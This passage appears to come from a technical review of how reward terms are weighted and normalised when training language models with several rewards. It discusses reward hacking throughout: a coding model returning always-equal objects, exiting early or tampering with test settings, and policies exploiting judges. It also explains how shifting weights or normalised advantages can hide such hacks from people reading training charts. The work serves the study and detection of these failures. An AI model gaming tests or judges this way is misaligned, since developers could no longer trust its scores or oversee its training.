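The same magnification can be useful when a term is sound. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which concerns training AI agents for caregiving, notes that GDPO gives large advantages to terms with little variance, such as safety violations, which ensures that they influence the update. If one answer in eight commits a violation, its normalised score on that term is −2.65. An equally rare exploit would be magnified just as much, so whether the magnification helps depends on how far the developer can trust the term.

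### An easy reward wins at most weights

Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often maximises it whatever its weight. They saw this under both GRPO and GDPO when they lowered the weight on the length reward. With GDPO, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME problems by only 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, as with GRPO.

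This supports one premise of the argument, that a policy learns to pursue whichever reward is easiest to earn. But it also suggests that a dynamic rule could move weights over a wide range without much effect. In these runs, the easy reward was length, and it improved first. A rule that gives more weight to lagging terms would therefore have moved weight from length to correctness, which is what the developers wanted.

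The length reward also had no flaw to exploit, since counting tokens is exact. The policy favoured brevity over correctness, and the correctness curve showed it. Reweighting pushes the policy towards the exploitable term only if that term is the one lagging, which is more likely with a judge's score than with a format check.

### Opposite results for GDPO

The worst failure of a reweighting method comes from the tests of DVAO. Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on maths with equal weights on correctness and on staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

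| Training method | Accuracy, 4B | Within limit, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Within limit, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.78% | 90.41% | 33.31% | 94.28% |
| GRPO on correctness alone | 39.91% | 77.84% | 52.57% | 63.47% |
| GRPO on the plain sum | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
| Per-term normalisation | 38.75% | 96.23% | 45.42% | 98.84% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 14.69% | 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 47.49% | 99.92% |

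After training with GDPO, both models were far less accurate than before, but almost all their answers were within the length limit. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 8.96% to zero. It looks as if the policy learned to satisfy the easy length term at the expense of the harder accuracy term.

Liu and colleagues had found the opposite. Averaged over their own five maths benchmarks, GDPO beat GRPO on all three models:

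| Model | Over limit before training | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 63.1% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 54.2% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 33.4% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

The two teams used the same length limit, number of answers per prompt (16) and number of training steps (500), but they started with very different models. Liu and colleagues used models that had already learned to reason at length and often exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues used base models, which had not yet been trained to do this. The base models' answers averaged about 800 tokens at first, and at least 90% were within the limit, so the length term was close to saturated from the start.

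Per-term normalisation can do harm in that situation. Suppose four answers in a group of 16 are correct, and one of those four is the only answer over the length limit. In the plain sum, that answer ties with the short wrong ones, because each earns one of the two rewards. After normalisation, the long correct answer gets −2.14 and the short wrong ones get −0.32 each. Training would strongly discourage the long answers that hard problems may need.

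The results on tool use fit this explanation. The second reward there was for correct formatting, which the untrained models managed at most 6% of the time, so that reward was far from saturated. GDPO was more accurate than the plain sum for both models, by 52.73% to 51.02% and by 60.13% to 58.38%.

But the explanation has a serious problem. Per-term normalisation, shown in the maths table, ranks the answers in each group exactly as GDPO does, yet it did about as well as the plain sum. GDPO adds only the batch-wide division, which cannot change the balance between correctness and length. The division can enlarge the update when few groups show any variation, but Jiang and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels uniform changes in gradient size. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the division made training more stable, and some runs failed to converge without it.

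The cause may therefore lie outside the weighting formula. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers all succeed or all fail, and looser clipping. Jiang and colleagues mention neither. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties often make GRPO collapse, with sudden drops in answer length and accuracy, so the GDPO runs may have hit an instability that the other runs avoided. An error in reimplementing GDPO is also possible. Jiang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, although a collapse at both model sizes makes chance a less likely explanation. Their description of the training curves doesn't discuss GDPO specifically, so it is unclear whether its answers became too short to solve the problems.

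One practitioner's experience also raises doubts about normalising every term. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training models on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes a search agent with five reward terms: answer quality, grounding in sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Four attempts to normalise the terms separately failed to beat a single combined reward that made credit for behaviour depend on correctness. Verma also calls this method GDPO, but it is a different algorithm from Liu and colleagues' GDPO. Verma attributes the result to correlation between the terms, which meant that normalising them separately produced updates that partly cancelled out and diluted the signal for correctness. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person's runs, and one of the four attempts ran out of memory while another was unstable.

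These failures show that a reweighting method can go badly wrong, but not that it pushes a policy towards flaws in a measure. None of them involved a policy finding such a flaw. In the maths runs, accuracy fell while length compliance rose, so the policy neglected a measured goal.

### What happens when some exploits stop paying

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides better evidence that pressure can shift between flaws, although the researchers changed the tests that produced the reward, not reward weights. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on an incomplete set of software tests with three known exploits: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early, or tamper with the test settings. A complete set of tests served as the outside evaluator. The pass rate on the incomplete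 tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

At about step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. In three copies, they blocked two exploits and left the third available. Sixty steps later, the remaining exploit accounted for 85% to 91% of hacks in each copy. Some concentration was inevitable, because the blocked exploits no longer passed the tests. More importantly, hacking increased. The remaining exploit alone appeared in 49% to 61% of answers, more than all three together when the copies were made.

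Lowering the weight on a flawed term may have a similar effect if other terms also have flaws. The comparison is loose, though, because blocking an exploit removes its reward completely, while reweighting usually only reduces it. Also, all three exploits in the coding experiment belonged to a single reward.

Beigi and colleagues trained another copy on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and then to 3%. After 80 steps, they switched back to the incomplete tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They count hacking as sustained when it reaches 25% in two evaluations in a row. If this carries over to changing weights, a term that loses weight and later regains it could bring back an old hack much faster than it first developed.

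The experiment also produced an early signal. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the task. They asked the model whether each program was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and what loophole would explain the mismatch. Two other models graded the replies. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three replies got high grades.

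This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also added information that the current hack rate lacked. Checkpoints with a high score but a hack rate below 5% reached an average hack rate of 37% within 20 steps, while checkpoints with a low score that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time reached 25%. During the 80 steps on the complete tests, the score stayed at around 0.73 even though hacking had almost stopped. The model could still recognise the exploits, which may explain why hacking came back so quickly.

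The researchers say the 0.35 threshold is descriptive, and report the same order of events at nearby values. Their method depends on knowing some exploits in advance, and they tested it only on coding. Hack rates at the end of training rose with model size, from 8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 48% for a 7-billion one and 65% for the 14-billion one. An experiment on a very small model could therefore miss the problem.

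### The nearest thing to a controlled test

The most direct test would be to plant a known flaw in one reward term and train the same model under several weighting rules, changing nothing else. No published experiment seems to do exactly this. The closest is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, which kept one exploitable minor reward fixed and changed how the training algorithm normalised it.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and a small extra reward, capped at 0.1 per episode, for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. The agent learned to predict well by staying in familiar situations. With standard GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent's success rate reached 34.4% early in training, then fell to zero by step 85, while its prediction accuracy approached 100%.

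As in the earlier examples, dividing by the standard deviation magnified the small reward in groups where every attempt failed the task. The software also pooled every step of the group's attempts, up to 200 values, and a rare score in a pool that large can get a very large advantage. The measured advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, both positive and negative.

| Extra reward | Normalisation | Success |
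|---|---|---|
| None | Standard GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction | Standard GRPO | 1.0% |
| Prediction | Standard GRPO, dropping groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction | Per-term, as in GDPO, with the contribution capped | 31.2% |
| Prediction | Subtracting the mean only | 51.6% |
| None | Subtracting the mean only | 52.6% |
| Random noise with the same variance | Standard GRPO | 23.4% |

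Each figure averages the last six evaluations of a run, and most rows come from a single run, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between 1.0% and 51.6% is too large to dismiss. Those two runs used the same reward at the same nominal weight and differed only in normalisation, so normalisation can determine whether a small exploitable reward is harmless or does serious damage.

Per-term normalisation did much better than standard GRPO here, which goes against the simple version of the pressure-shift argument. This result fits the reply in the group-of-eight example, because the method limited the reward's contribution after normalising it. Per-term normalisation still did worse than using no extra reward. A second run ended at 42.2%, and both runs scored below their baselines in a larger evaluation.

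The random reward shows that exploitability matters as well as influence. It had the same variance as the prediction reward, but the agent could do nothing to raise it. Success fell by 26 percentage points without the agent ever getting stuck at zero.

Subtracting only the mean can also fail. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use runs, the model did not learn the required format when trained this way. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found a similar trade-off with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Its agents could press a button that relieved all their simulated needs at once, and they pressed it more often before their success at the main task declined. The paper suggests that normalisation let the frequent reward from the button outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. But when the main task was the only source of reward, 11 of 20 agents learned it with normalisation and none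 of 20 learned it without. The paper describes the extension to GRPO as untested speculation.

Li and colleagues came close to the missing test in another way in their experiments with several rewards. They planted a faulty reward for negative answers and compared a plain average with MO-GRPO. Correctness collapsed under both. But the model could earn that reward immediately on almost any prompt, so the term never lagged and there was no reason for any rule to raise its weight.

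A better test would use a judge with a planted loophole that the policy does not find immediately, and vary how hard it is for the policy to genuinely improve. It would count uses of the loophole directly and measure real quality with an outside evaluator. If the pressure-shift argument is right, the policy should find the loophole sooner under DRBO's inverse version than under fixed weights, and the gap should widen as genuine improvement gets harder. Under the delta version, the policy might find the loophole later but adopt it faster.

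## The case for weighting each term by how far it can be trusted

Most of the rules compared so far set a term's weight from its own scores or gradients, which do not show whether a higher score still means a better answer. A judge's average score can rise by the same amount, with the same spread within groups, whether the model is writing better or exploiting the judge.

On the third view, a term should keep its weight only while it still tracks real quality, which a developer has to check against some other measure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that when a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its score from that model almost always improves, but its true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

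Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a weighting rule in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They look for the "proxy point", the score beyond which more reward means worse quality, and adjust the weights so that each term reaches that score and stops there.

### Finding the thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was METEOR, which compares a reply's wording with that of a reference reply. The other was an intent score, which checks whether the reply has the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question. To represent real quality, they averaged six other metrics, three for overlap with the reference and three for the variety and length of the text. When they trained on either reward alone, with no penalty for drifting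 from the original model, this average rose and then fell.

The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. The researchers therefore plotted quality against both scores, fitted a surface to the points and found its peak. The scores at the peak differed from the thresholds they had found for each reward separately, and worked better as thresholds in training. Because a threshold depends on which other terms are in the sum, a developer who adds or drops a term may have to measure the thresholds again.

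### Lagrange multipliers as weights

The most successful version of the method, ξ-PPO, solves this problem:

maximise v₀ subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every reward term i

Here vᵢ is the policy's average score on term i and θᵢ is that term's threshold. The quantity to maximise, v₀, is a reward for staying close to the original model. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, ξᵢ, a variable that turns the constraint into part of the objective:

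v₀ + Σᵢ ξᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

The policy tries to raise this total while the multipliers move to lower it. Each multiplier acts as the weight on its reward term, and its update is

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

where η is a step size. A term below its threshold gains weight, and a term above it loses weight. To stop the weights from growing without limit, Moskovitz and colleagues use wᵢ = tanh(ξᵢ), which lies between −1 and 1. This also multiplies each step by 1 − wᵢ². With N reward terms, the advantage is

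A = (N − Σᵢwᵢ)A₀ + ΣᵢwᵢAᵢ

where A₀ is the advantage for staying close to the original model.

Their thresholds were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. Suppose both weights start at zero, METEOR is exactly on its threshold and η is 10. The table shows one step with intent below its threshold and one with intent above it.

| | Intent score of 0.44 | Intent score of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold (θ − v) | +0.04 | −0.04 |
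| New multiplier | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| New weight on intent | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| New weight on staying close to the original model | 1.62 | 2.38 |

Below the threshold, training favours replies that score well on intent. Above it, the weight is negative, so training discourages those replies and pulls the policy back more strongly towards the original model. The negative weight applies to every high score, whether or not the reply exploited a flaw to get it. The rule controls the average score but not which replies produce it.

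Another version, μ-PPO, treats the thresholds as minimum scores and keeps every weight between 0 and 1, so it can stop rewarding a term but cannot push that term's score back down. In the experiments, its intent score drifted above the threshold, which may explain why it performed slightly worse than ξ-PPO.

### How well the thresholds worked

Both versions produced better replies than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, as measured by the six-metric average. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find PPO's best weights, the same number they used to find the thresholds. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO also remained more stable than PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

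The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Setting them 10% too high let the policy push both scores beyond the range where they were useful, which also hurt quality.

However, this evidence does not show whether people would prefer the replies. The researchers chose their quality metric because it falls when a policy over-optimises either reward, and they say they did not design it to model human preferences. They also used it to find the thresholds and to grade the results, so it was not an independent check. The comparison with PPO is still reasonably fair, because PPO's weights also came from a search.

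### Making the multipliers faster and steadier

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ξ-PPO with a single reward model and found that the tanh bound made the multiplier react too slowly, so it stayed high for too long after the policy had met the constraint. The delay comes from the factor 1 − wᵢ². If a multiplier has climbed to 2, its weight is 0.964 and the factor is only 0.07. With the step size used above, an overshoot of 0.04 then lowers the weight to 0.962.

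Dai and colleagues instead clipped the multiplier to between −1 and 1. The same overshoot would then lower a weight of 1 to 0.6. The delay mattered in their runs because large batches left few training steps, and it may matter less in longer runs. Moskovitz and colleagues had noticed a similar delay and reduced it by using low momentum in the multiplier updates.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid updating multipliers altogether. They want a model to be as helpful as possible while its average harmfulness score, from a separate classifier, stays below a limit. They maximise

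helpfulness − λ × max(harmfulness − limit, 0)

with a fixed λ. The effective weight on harmfulness is zero below the limit and −λ above it, so the penalty takes full effect as soon as the average crosses the limit. If helpfulness lies between 0 and R, choosing λ of at least R/ε guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. With R = 1 and λ = 20, for example, the excess is at most 0.05. The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach, and in practice the researchers use a moderate λ without calculating R.

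People preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. Some of that improvement may have come from a new harm classifier rather than from the penalty. An earlier classifier gave a harm score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist it isn't realistic to pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The new classifier gave the same reply 0.05. A constraint on the earlier classifier's score would have discouraged this harmless reply, no matter how well the penalty worked.

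Multipliers can also make training circle a solution without settling on it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a problem whose simplest case has two numbers, x and y. One player changes x to raise the product xy, while the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but ordinary simultaneous updates spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update, or 64% after 100 updates. For problems of this kind, theory guarantees convergence only for the average over all the updates, but developers release the final model.

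Their remedy is to predict the next gradient and correct each update accordingly. They prove that the final policy and multipliers then converge, provided that rewards are bounded, the original model gives every possible answer some probability, and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin. For a neural network, which cannot represent every possible policy, they prove convergence only to a point near the solution. An exact target leaves no margin, so the theorem suits the minimum scores in μ-PPO better than the exact targets in ξ-PPO. The theorem also takes the thresholds as given, so the algorithm can converge just as reliably when they are badly chosen.

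### Paying for an easy term only after a harder one

A developer who trusts one term much more than another can use a simpler method, which needs no multipliers. Liu and colleagues make one reward conditional on another:

r̃ₖ = rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

The model receives the easier reward, k, only when the harder reward, l, reaches a threshold t. In the maths runs that used this rule, k was length and l was correctness, so only correct answers could receive the length reward. Researchers had used the idea before, and Liu and colleagues adopted it because lowering the weight on an easy reward often had little effect.

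In the earlier group of eight answers, four short wrong guesses had a higher average advantage than four long attempts, two of which were right. With the conditional reward, the guesses earn nothing. Under GRPO, the two right answers then get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The long attempts now average +0.58, so training favours them over guessing.

The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

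| Which answers can earn the length reward | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Only correct short answers | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Conditioning raised GDPO's average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, with the largest gain on the difficult AIME problems. Under GRPO, it made answers longer but did not improve average accuracy. Conditioning did make the weights work as intended under both algorithms, so that lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

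The method works well here because software can check the final answer to a maths problem. If the harder term were a judge that could give full marks to an empty page, a model that fooled the judge would collect the easy reward as well. Conditioning also does not fix flaws in the easy term, so a model that answers correctly could still earn extra reward by exploiting a clarity judge.

### Weak and strong reward models

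Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer evidence that unreliable terms cause the trouble. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, on four reward models. To measure reliability, they tested how often each model picked the image that people preferred in two collections of human judgements. They classed CLIP (60.3%) and HPS (72.9%) as weak, and ICT (87.6%) and HP (88.5%) as strong. Both strong models and one of the two collections came from the group's earlier work, which may have tilted the test in those models' favour.

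Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared new images with examples of how each reward model tends to fail. If it found damage, it removed the reward model responsible and returned training to an earlier checkpoint. It removed HPS at step 200 because the images had become over-saturated, with vertical stripes, and CLIP at step 600 because they had become blurred and pixelated. ICT and HP stayed until the end. GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time on a separate set of 200 images.

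The next table compares several ways of training with the original generator. The method with separate targets first generates 50 images for each prompt, then trains towards the best combinations of scores among them.

| Training method | Images better on both strong rewards | Images better on all four | Images worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Strong rewards weighted four times as heavily | 29.5% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
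| Separate targets for each prompt | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Separate targets, removing failing rewards | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Giving the reliable models more weight helped only slightly. Removing the failing rewards helped more, roughly doubling the share of images that improved on all four (third and fourth rows). These measures use the same reward models as training, but ten people who compared images also preferred the full method to a fixed weighting about 80% of the time. The full method also included further training on the two strong rewards, so removal may not be the only reason people preferred it.

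Accuracy did not fully predict which reward would fail first, since HPS failed before CLIP despite being more accurate. ICT and HP also caused damage in some examples, so even a strong reward model can fail if a policy trains on it hard enough.

Ba and colleagues also checked whether ordinary reward statistics could have replaced GPT-4o. For one prompt, human experts judged that HPS had begun to damage the images at step 200. Neither the average scores nor their standard deviations changed sharply at that point. A measure of how far each reward's scores had moved from a reference distribution did jump, but for all four rewards at once, so it could not identify the cause. The average HPS score for that prompt fell slightly, from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.253 at step 200. A policy usually raises the score it exploits, so the scores do not fit the usual pattern, and the evidence against HPS is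 how the images looked.

### The need for trusted outside data

The main objection to this approach is that a developer needs trustworthy data to set the thresholds or measure reliability. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need at least some access to the true measure of quality. If a developer already has such a measure, training on it directly might seem simpler.

One reply is that a measure can be impractical for scoring every answer but still usable for occasional checks. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human raters. They also built a version that searches for thresholds within a single run. It trains to one pair of thresholds, measures quality, and uses the result to choose the next pair. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and still gave strong results.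 However, the workable thresholds covered a small range, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good pair.

Using the measure only occasionally should also make it harder to exploit, because the policy receives no reward from it for individual answers. But the measure still influences training, so the developer needs a separate measure as the outside evaluator.

A harder problem is that a term's reliability changes as the policy changes. Dai and colleagues measured this by training small reward models to imitate a large one, which stood in for human judgement. They classed the policy's answers as unfamiliar if they contained any token that was very unlikely under the small model's training data, and as familiar otherwise. In three runs, the small model agreed with the large one on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving familiar answers, but on only 58% to 62% of those involving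 unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar answers became more common as the policy's training continued, so a reliability score measured at the start would have been too high later.

Thresholds can go out of date in the same way. When Dai and colleagues ran ξ-PPO, it held the small model's score near the threshold, but the large model's score kept changing. The same score from the small model could therefore correspond to different levels of quality at different times.

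Dai and colleagues try to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Their method, BSPO, strongly penalises tokens with a probability below about 1 in 10,000 under the reward model's training data. In a test judged by GPT-4o, ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps but only 46.8% after 158, while BSPO's win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. However, BSPO could rule out good answers of a kind absent from the reward model's training data, and Dai and colleagues leave extending it to several reward models for future work.

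Ba and colleagues address the problem by repeating their check throughout training. Each check cost about 1.5 cents, and together they made up 0.4% of the training cost. However, GPT-4o was checking for failures that the researchers had already collected, so it might have missed a new kind.

### When the terms share a blind spot

Like balancing, weighting by trust cannot discourage an exploit that every term rewards. Suppose two judges score an honest answer 0.7 and 0.6, and an exploitative one 0.9 and 0.8. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the exploitative answer wins by 0.2 whichever judge gets more weight.

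Combining the judges' scores more cautiously doesn't help either. Using only the lower score still favours the exploitative answer, by 0.8 to 0.6. Another common method subtracts a penalty when judges disagree, but these judges disagree by the same amount on both answers, so the penalty doesn't change which one wins. A developer who estimated reliability from agreement between judges would conclude that both judges deserved more trust.

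Dai and colleagues tested both of these methods with four reward models that differed only in their random seed. They still found over-optimisation and suggest that all four models may overrate the same unfamiliar answers. Taking the lowest score helped in the GPT-4o test, where the policy's win rate against the starting model was 53.2% after 79 steps and 51.8% after 158. That was better than ordinary PPO but well below BSPO.

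Scores from reward models with different designs can also rise or fall together. When Ba and colleagues trained only on CLIP for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%. Both measure how well an image matches its prompt. The scores from HPS and HP, which predict human preferences, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. A developer who used ICT to check CLIP would have seen steady improvement, even though ICT was one of the strong models.

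A threshold can limit the damage from an error that all the terms share, because scores above it earn no extra reward. But the developer can find the right threshold only with a measure that does not share the error. If the judges and the human raters both overrate confident phrasing, the developer will set the threshold too high.

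## Whether moving weights make a hack easier or harder to see

Moving the weights can make a hack harder to see in quantities that the training code calculates after weighting or normalising, such as the total reward and the advantages. But the raw score on a reward term doesn't depend on its weight, so anyone who plots the terms separately can still see when the model neglects a measured goal.

### Totals that are not comparable over time

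Suppose correctness and a judge's score both start at 0.60 with equal weights. Later, correctness falls to 0.50 and the judge's score rises to 0.95. Over the same period, a rule that favours the weakest term moves the weights to 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for the judge's score.

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Judge's score | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Total at the current weights | 0.60 | 0.59 |
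| Total at equal weights | 0.60 | 0.725 |

The training total stays almost flat, which hides the change in the scores. At equal weights, the new scores would have raised the total by 0.125, but moving weight from the high score to the low one lowered it by 0.135. A change in weights can also look like sudden progress. If the weights went back to equal while the model stayed the same, the total would jump from 0.59 to 0.725.

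Weights this uneven are realistic. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), that raises the weight on reward terms that score below the average of all the terms, vary a lot relative to their own mean, or have stopped improving. At the default settings, the signal for below-average scores alone would give two terms scoring 0.50 and 0.95 weights of 0.83 and 0.17.

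Fixed weights make the total comparable over time, but it can still mislead. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on maths with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the hack looked like progress on the chart. A sudden jump like this might make someone look more closely, but they would have no reason to if the total stayed flat.

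A fixed average can also mislead when the finished models are compared. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three maths benchmarks:

| Training method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
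| DRBO, inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

The average ranks AMRP last among the trained models, yet only AMRP made the model more accurate than it was before training.

Yuan and colleagues also counted answers that were wrong but short and well formatted. These became common under fixed equal weights and much rarer under AMRP. Such a count doesn't depend on the weights and, unlike separate averages, shows which scores occur together in the same answer.

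### Advantages that lose the size of a jump

Normalised advantages are even less informative than totals, because dividing by the spread removes the scale of the scores. Suppose a judge gives 15 of 16 answers the same score and gives the other a higher one because it uses a phrase the judge overrates. With the sample standard deviation, that answer's normalised score is 3.75 whether the phrase added 0.01 points or 100. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove a corresponding limit for penalties, showing that no advantage in a group of K answers can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, however harshly a developer punishes a hack.

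The same division makes trivial differences look large. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division improved quality and diversity when the reward came from a noisy learned model.

Average advantages don't help reveal a hack, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Advantages also don't show a general rise in scores. Liu and colleagues note that two answers that both score 2 get advantages of zero, just like two that both score 0.

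Plain GRPO already normalises the total reward. Per-term normalisation also normalises each term separately, so the advantages no longer show when one term's scores have spread out far more than the others'.

In the household simulation from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, normalisation magnified a small prediction reward that would barely have shown on a chart of total reward. Each reward's share of the spread would have shown what was driving the updates, but the training runs logged only batch averages. The prediction score was more informative, and a warning rule that combined it with episode length and the randomness of the model's outputs gave 13 to 73 steps' notice of three collapses.

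### Terms that every answer exploits

An exploit produces the strongest advantage when it is rare and none at all when every answer uses it. The audit paper by Li and colleagues gives the formula. If k of K answers earn a pass/fail reward, each of them gets

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

For a group of 16 in which only the exploit earns the reward, the advantages on that term are:

| Answers using the exploit | Advantage of each exploiting answer | Advantage of each honest answer |
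|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −0.97 |
| 15 | +0.25 | −3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | none left |

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary training on correctness. As nearly all answers become correct, the few remaining mistakes get increasingly large negative advantages. If the reward comes from a judge that the model has learned to fool, the few remaining honest answers get these large negative advantages instead.

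*Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that a reward component drops out of the GRPO advantage once it becomes constant. At that point, a hacked term no longer encourages the hack, but it doesn't discourage it either, so the model will keep using the exploit unless another term or a penalty discourages it.

Rules based on variance treat a reward term as mastered when its scores barely vary. He and colleagues regard the small remaining variation as noise, but when the model is exploiting the judge, that variation may come from the last honest answers. Suppose that in a batch of 256 answers, 255 pass a pass/fail judge by exploiting it, one honest answer fails, and half of the answers are correct. SAW would give the judge's term only 6% of the weight. This softens the penalty on the honest answer, but the chart of the weights looks the same as if the model had mastered the skill.

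When all answers in a group get the same score, that score is usually high. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), all answers scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of such groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. But high scores can be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges used in training with a separate reference panel. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger judge, the two sets of scores stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria newly marked as satisfied in medicine and 19% to 28% in science.

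A uniform term drops out of the advantages under fixed weights too. A variance-based rule also lowers the term's weight, which seems to confirm that the model has finished learning.

### GPRL: splitting preference into dimensions

The best evidence that a weighting scheme can expose hacking comes from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). Its method, GPRL, splits a judgement of overall quality into several dimensions and tracks how the balance between them changes.

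An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score. GPRL uses a General Preference Model, which compares answers in pairs. The model represents each answer by two numbers, a and b, on each dimension. The comparison between answers i and j on one dimension is

s(i, j) = bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ

A positive result favours answer i, and swapping the answers reverses the sign. Unlike a single score, this formula can represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

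The main experiments used three dimensions, which the preference model learned from data. Umer and colleagues describe them as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. For each dimension, GPRL averages an answer's comparisons with the rest of its rollout group and normalises the result separately. It then multiplies each result by that dimension's weight, λ, and adds them up. The weights can vary by prompt, but the main experiments set them all to 1.

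Umer and colleagues state when a hack on a single dimension will fail. Compare a balanced answer with an exploitative one that does better on one dimension and worse on all the others. The balanced answer gets the higher advantage if

sum of (λ × loss) over the other dimensions > λ × gain on the exploited dimension

where the losses and gain are differences in normalised scores. If the exploit gains 1.5 on one dimension and loses 0.8 on each of the other two, it fails, because 1.6 is greater than 1.5. If it loses only 0.5 on each, it succeeds. Normalisation makes failure more likely by limiting how much an answer can gain on any one dimension.

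They contrast this with a single reward score, under which the answer with the higher score always wins. But a single score can also be a weighted sum of several dimensions, and the exploit would then lose whenever its weighted losses outweighed its gain. That condition compares only one pair of answers, so it doesn't establish how often real exploits meet it, and an exploit that doesn't lower the score on any other dimension never meets it.

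### The variance profile and the controller

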